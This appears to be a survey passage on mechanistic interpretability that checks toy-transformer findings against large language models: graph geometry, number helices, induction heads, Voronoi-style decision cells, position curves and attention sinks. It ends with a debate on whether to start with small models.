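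### Small closed tasks

Text differs from these tasks in ways that affect what a model has to learn. Some words are thousands of times as common as others, while Muşat's 17 numbers all occur equally often. The direct path in Elhage and colleagues' model stores which words tend to follow which, but it would be of little use in most of the toy tasks. Words can also have several meanings, which a model must use context to tell apart, whereas a token in the toy tasks usually has the same meaning wherever it occurs.

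Short sequences make it easier for an attention head to select a single token. Suppose one token's attention score is 8 higher than all the others, which are equal. Among 8 tokens, it gets 99.8% of the attention. Among a million, it gets only 0.3%, because the many small weights add up. A head that seems to select a single token in a toy model could therefore fail to do so in a long text unless the gap in its scores were much larger.

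A closed task also lets researchers calculate the correct internal state for every input, which is how Shai and colleagues could predict a fractal. For natural language, they expect the space of possible beliefs to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it in some unknown way. Calculating the correct beliefs for comparison would also be impractical.

Many toy models see every possible input during training. Adhikari's model and the torus model did, so both could succeed by memorising. *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty, 2026) tests whether a model that only has to memorise a structured world will represent that world's structure.

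Each model's world is a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. The model receives one node and must output a node that the first one links to. It has no other information about the graph. The main models had eight layers, four heads, 128 dimensions and about 1.6 million parameters, and the graphs had 60 nodes. After training, at least 99.9% of the answers were correct for every type of graph.

Reddy and colleagues then compared the distance between two nodes' internal vectors with the number of steps between the nodes in the graph. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two distances put all pairs of nodes in the same order. The table gives averages over ten seeds for models that read either a single node or a walk through the graph.

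| Graph | Links | Correlation, single node | Correlation, walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each node to the next | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Cycle | As in the chain, with the last node linked to the first | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 3-regular | Three links per node | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Small-world | Mostly to near neighbours on a ring, with some random shortcuts | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Star | One hub and many outer nodes | undefined | undefined |

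The models memorised the chain perfectly but did not arrange its nodes in anything like a line. Structure in the data is therefore not enough to produce a matching geometry. The training objective also has to reward that geometry, and this one did not, because a model only needs to memorise 59 unrelated facts to name the next node in the chain.

The result for the cycle is less informative because its links run in one direction. The node just behind is 59 steps away, but on a circle it would be as close as the node just ahead. Over all ordered pairs these cases cancel out, so even a perfect circle would have a correlation of zero. However, when Reddy and colleagues made all links run both ways, the chain and the cycle still had much weaker geometry than the small-world and 3-regular graphs.

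They attribute the differences to symmetry. If nodes are interchangeable in the task, many arrangements work equally well, and training doesn't favor the one that matches the graph. Shortcuts make the nodes less alike. In one test, adding shortcuts to a regular ring reduced its symmetries from 120 to 1, and the correlation rose.

Overlapping answers are a simpler explanation. In the small-world graph, nearby nodes often link to the same nodes, so they have similar answers, and *Context Staircase* suggests that tokens with similar answers get similar embeddings. In the one-way chain and cycle, no two nodes have the same answer. The test with shortcuts doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because shortcuts also change distances in the graph. But Reddy and colleagues found the same overall pattern in a model with only an embedding and a linear layer, where overlap between answers is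 the most obvious source of geometry.

Increasing d from 32 to 256 dimensions did not make the geometry clearer. The chain and cycle remained disordered, and the small-world graph kept roughly the same correlation. In the 3-regular graph, the geometry weakened as d grew, the opposite of what Bhalla and colleagues found for sorting. A bottleneck can therefore create or disrupt order, depending on the task.

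Reddy and colleagues warn that UMAP plots can look highly structured even when they badly distort distances, so they use them only as illustrations and base their conclusions on distances in the full space. They also acknowledge that their measurements could miss order that doesn't preserve distances. For example, numbers placed on a circle with a frequency of 5 are perfectly ordered even though consecutive numbers lie far apart.

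## Toy findings checked in large language models

To check a toy finding in a large language model, researchers first look for the same pattern in the large model's vectors or attention weights. They then change the pattern and see whether the model's predictions change.

### Number circles become helices

Toy models of modular addition place numbers on circles and add them by combining angles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for such circles in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

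Ordinary sums do not wrap around, so circles alone are not enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the vector of a number a as a straight line combined with four circles:

h_a = C (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a fitted matrix, and T is the number of steps after which a circle repeats. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, so the whole shape is called a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, the number 37 is at 252° and 25 is at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is equivalent to 72°, the angle of their sum, 62. All four periods divide 100, so 62 and 162 have the same angle on every circle, and only the linear part distinguishes them. The periods fit decimal notation, whereas the frequencies in the toy models had no such connection.

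To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a′ + b and replaced the vector of a′ with an approximation of the vector of another number, a. They measured how much this raised the logit of a + b. The table shows the results at the best layer for each replacement.

| Replacement | Rise in the logit of a + b |
|---|---|
| The actual vector of a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
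| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. However, the helix does not fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers. The principal components did better than the helix at dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J computes a + b across its 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into logits. GPT-J could solve 80% of the prompts with all but about 1% of the neurons fixed at their average values.

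The interventions do not show how the MLPs turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, which is the central step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs multiply sines and cosines, as in the Clock algorithm, but could not isolate this multiplication. Their evidence covers only the step's inputs and outputs, which a method closer to the Pizza algorithm could also connect, so it is too early to call the method a Clock. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, possibly because its MLPs have a different design.

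### Induction heads with looser matching

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in two-layer attention-only models. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported these heads in larger language models and argued that they account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Their evidence was causal for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for larger ones.

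Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by using repeated strings of random tokens. This test finds heads that copy, but it doesn't show what else those heads do in ordinary text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining a head across a broad sample of text, and apply it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Induction heads in the model's early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers use looser matches, such as translations, antonyms or the first items of two lists.

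In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. To explain this, Luger and colleagues split the head's vectors into features, which are directions that a second model has learned to associate with recognisable content. The most important query feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the most important key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would. Only the QK side differs from the toy version, so it helped to study the QK and OV matrices separately, as Elhage and colleagues proposed.

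Other heads do not fit the picture from toy models, in which each head has one role. Researchers already knew of an early head that helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the two parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs. But when they tried every year from 1000 to 1999, they found that the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the features had suggested. In a toy model with a dozen tokens, a researcher can run such a check for every input.

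A head in the middle layers was harder to understand. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. But many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text did not clearly follow this pattern. In one, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to a Zambian charity's name and had written features for Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Heads in a one-layer model can't work together in this way.

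Toy models have also produced attention superposition, in which a behaviour is spread over several heads and can't be understood from any one of them. Luger and colleagues suspect that it occurs in large language models but know of no confirmed case. Bushnaq and colleagues found parts of a 67-million-parameter model that span several heads, which gives some support to that suspicion.

### Decision regions in thousands of dimensions

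The torus model's unembedding divides a sphere into weighted cells, one for each token. In Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, the same idea applies to the whole residual stream of a large model. They give each token j a centre c_j and a weight ν_j, and assign a vector z to the token with the smallest value of |z − c_j|² − ν_j. If w_j is the token's unembedding vector and b_j its bias, the right choice is

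c_j = w_j/2,  ν_j = b_j + |w_j|²/4

The value then equals |z|² minus the token's logit. Since |z|² is the same for all tokens, the token with the highest logit has the smallest value. Mathematicians call such a division a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram.

This result holds for any linear unembedding, so it needs no experiment, but whether the cells also reflect meaning has to be tested. Ma and Wolfinger measured how well a linear classifier could separate animal words from plant words, using either a representation of the cells or rescaled unembedding vectors. In Microsoft's Phi-2, the error was 11.1% with cells and 12.1% with vectors, a small difference given that results varied by about five percentage points between runs. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the vectors gave the lower error, 8.7% against 10.8%.

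They also used the cells to look for hierarchies, such as "animal" above "dog". Their score for token j dominating token k is

ν_j − ν_k − |c_j − c_k|²

The score is the amount by which j's logit exceeds k's at the point c_k. Ma and Wolfinger interpret a positive score as the cell of k lying inside the cell of j, which can't be literally true because the cells of different tokens do not overlap. The score can still be a useful sign of hierarchy. After subtracting a baseline for random words, they identified 59% to 88% of the relations in four categories in Phi-2, compared with about 51% for a random control. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, they identified 45% to 92%.

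The Geometric Lens labels vectors in earlier layers by running each vector through the remaining layers, with its position attending only to itself, and noting which cell it reaches. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the leading label in Phi-2 around layers 20 to 25 was "Paris" with no space before it. In later layers, it was the correct token, which begins with a space.

The Geometric Lens was also useful on misleading prompts. One prompt described a world in which Marseille and Lyon had swapped names, then asked which city the Louvre is in. On prompts of this kind about Paris, Phi-2's final answer was never right, but the Geometric Lens's label at layer 20 was right 56% of the time. Patchscopes, an existing method that inserts a vector into a separate prompt, was right 55% of the time. On similar prompts about London, the Geometric Lens found the right answer only 6% of the time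 in Gemma-2-9B.

These labels are harder to interpret than the regions in a one-layer toy. Blocking later attention changes the computation, so a label shows what the model would predict without any further context, which may differ from what the vector contributes in the normal run. Ma and Wolfinger have not yet tested the labels by intervening on the model. Their two-dimensional drawings, unlike Mahajne and Moldwin's map, also require a separately trained network that compresses vectors to a plane and reconstructs them.

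### Position as a separate curve

In Mahajne and Moldwin's model, the position embeddings form a ladder. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, looked for a similar structure in every layer of several language models. They split the vector at position t of text c into four parts:

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

Here μ is the average over all vectors. The position part pos_t is the average at position t over many texts, minus μ, and the context part ctx_c is the average over one text, minus μ. The last part is the remainder, which includes much of the information about individual tokens.

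In GPT-2, the position parts form a smooth curve, often a spiral, that occupies about 11 of the 768 dimensions. The curve is nearly orthogonal to the context parts, with a typical cosine of about 0.05. Menary and colleagues proved that fully separating position and token information requires orthogonal subspaces. GPT-2 has enough dimensions to come close to this, while a two-dimensional toy model does not.

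The separation helps explain what individual heads do. Song and Zhong split attention scores in the same way and found that attention to neighbouring tokens came mainly from the position parts, while in induction heads, attention to the token to be copied came mainly from the other parts. This matches the two steps of the toy construction, in which one head attends to an earlier token by position and another matches content.

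The position curve is much less prominent in some other models. The table shows the curve's size relative to the variation among all the vectors, averaged over layers, and its typical cosine with the context parts.

| Model | Text | Relative size of position | Cosine with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | Web pages | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | Web pages | 0.14 | 0.19 |
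| Llama 2 | Wikipedia | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 | Code | 0.21 | 0.19 |

A likely reason is that these models encode position differently. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token embedding, as most of the toy models do. Llama 2 uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. If a query at position i turns by iφ and a key at position j by jφ, their dot product depends on position only through the distance i − j. The model then relies less on position information in the residual stream. But the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rotary embeddings. Either way, a diagram of token and position embeddings added together describes GPT-2 better than Llama 2.

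Position geometry also depends on the training data. Song and Zhong trained a four-layer transformer to add numbers written digit by digit, and its position geometry was jagged. Slow waves accounted for about 50% of the pattern, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. The model was more than 99% accurate on numbers with five to ten digits, the lengths it had seen in training, but less than 20% accurate on shorter ones. Song and Zhong suspect that the jagged geometry causes this failure, but they did not test that directly.

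### Attention sinks as an off switch

In many language models, many heads attend mostly to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its value vector is usually very small, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream, but its own residual vector is often unusually long. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) built a toy model to explain this combination.

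The Bigram-Backcopy task has 64 characters and a start token. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities based on how often characters follow each other in Shakespeare. Each of the three most frequent characters ("t", "e" and the space) is instead followed by a copy of the character before it, so "at" is followed by "a".

Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, one head and an MLP on this task. The MLP learned the ordinary character frequencies, and the head learned to copy. After the three trigger characters, the head attends to the preceding position. After all other characters, where copying would make the prediction worse, it attends to the start token. Attention weights must sum to one, so the head avoids copying by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

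Suppose the start token has a score of α and each of n other tokens has a score of 0. The start token's share of the attention is then e^α/(e^α + n). With 100 other tokens, that is 60% for α = 5 and 99.5% for α = 10. In a simplified version of the model, Guo and colleagues prove that two changes reinforce each other during training:

- If the start token's value adds the same small amount to every logit, it has no effect on the prediction, so training keeps increasing α, roughly as half the logarithm of training time.
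- If α is large, almost all of the start token's value reaches the output, so training removes whatever part of that value would disturb the prediction.

The attention sink behaviour studied in toy transformers also appears in Llama 2-7B, where one head in layer 16 treats the first token as a sink on Wikipedia text but not on computer code. Setting this head's output to zero made predictions much worse for code but hardly affected them for Wikipedia text. This is good evidence that the sink effectively turns that head off.

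To study the training process, they used saved versions of OLMo-7B, whose developers published its weights from many stages of training. The table compares the results.

| Property of the sink token | Theory | Toy experiments | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score grows with the logarithm of training time | yes | yes | inconclusive |
| Its value vector shrinks | yes | yes | yes |
| Other tokens all give it nearly the same score | yes | yes | yes |
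| Its residual vector grows linearly | inconclusive | yes | yes |

Nobody had previously reported the nearly equal scores, so the toy model led to a new observation about large models. However, the OLMo results come mainly from one layer and a short prompt about summer and winter. The full stop in that prompt also became a sink, whereas in the toy model only the start token did.

The unusually long residual vectors appeared only in toy models with at least three layers. They disappeared when Guo and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent instead of the Adam optimiser, but the attention sinks remained. This fits a result from GPT-2, where removing LayerNorm made the first token's residual vector much shorter but left most of the sinks in place.

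The toy model also suggests a way to prevent sinks. When Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with ReLU, which allows all of a head's weights to be zero, no sinks formed. They did not try this in a large model, but they cite Xiangming Gu and colleagues (2024), who prevented sinks in language models with up to a billion parameters by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid.

### Should research start small?

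Induction heads are the clearest success of starting with small models. But they are only one of a model's many mechanisms, and researchers disagree about whether explaining all of them is still a sensible goal.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years pursuing a full account of a model's mechanisms. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The full account has proved difficult, and other needs have become more urgent. Models have behaved in unwanted ways that need investigating, and newer models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious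 reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition in 128 dimensions, is a co-author.

Cammarata makes the most optimistic case on the other side, also without relying on toy models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that predates Lindsey's update, argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because they could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, blames that model's architecture and weak tools. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

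The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related results from Goodfire on language models. For example, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. The post also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished architectures.

If Cammarata is right, the crowding in two-dimensional toys is a poor guide to the neurons of large models, but it would still be relevant to their embeddings, because large models have far more tokens than dimensions. Readable neurons would also not fully explain a model. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe what many neurons respond to, but they could not say how those neurons add two numbers.

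Researchers can also start from the large model and build the toy afterwards. Guo and colleagues did this with attention sinks, which others had already observed in language models. Luger and colleagues want to find a confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model and then build a toy that reproduces it, because it is unclear whether the existing toys capture anything that happens in real models' attention heads.
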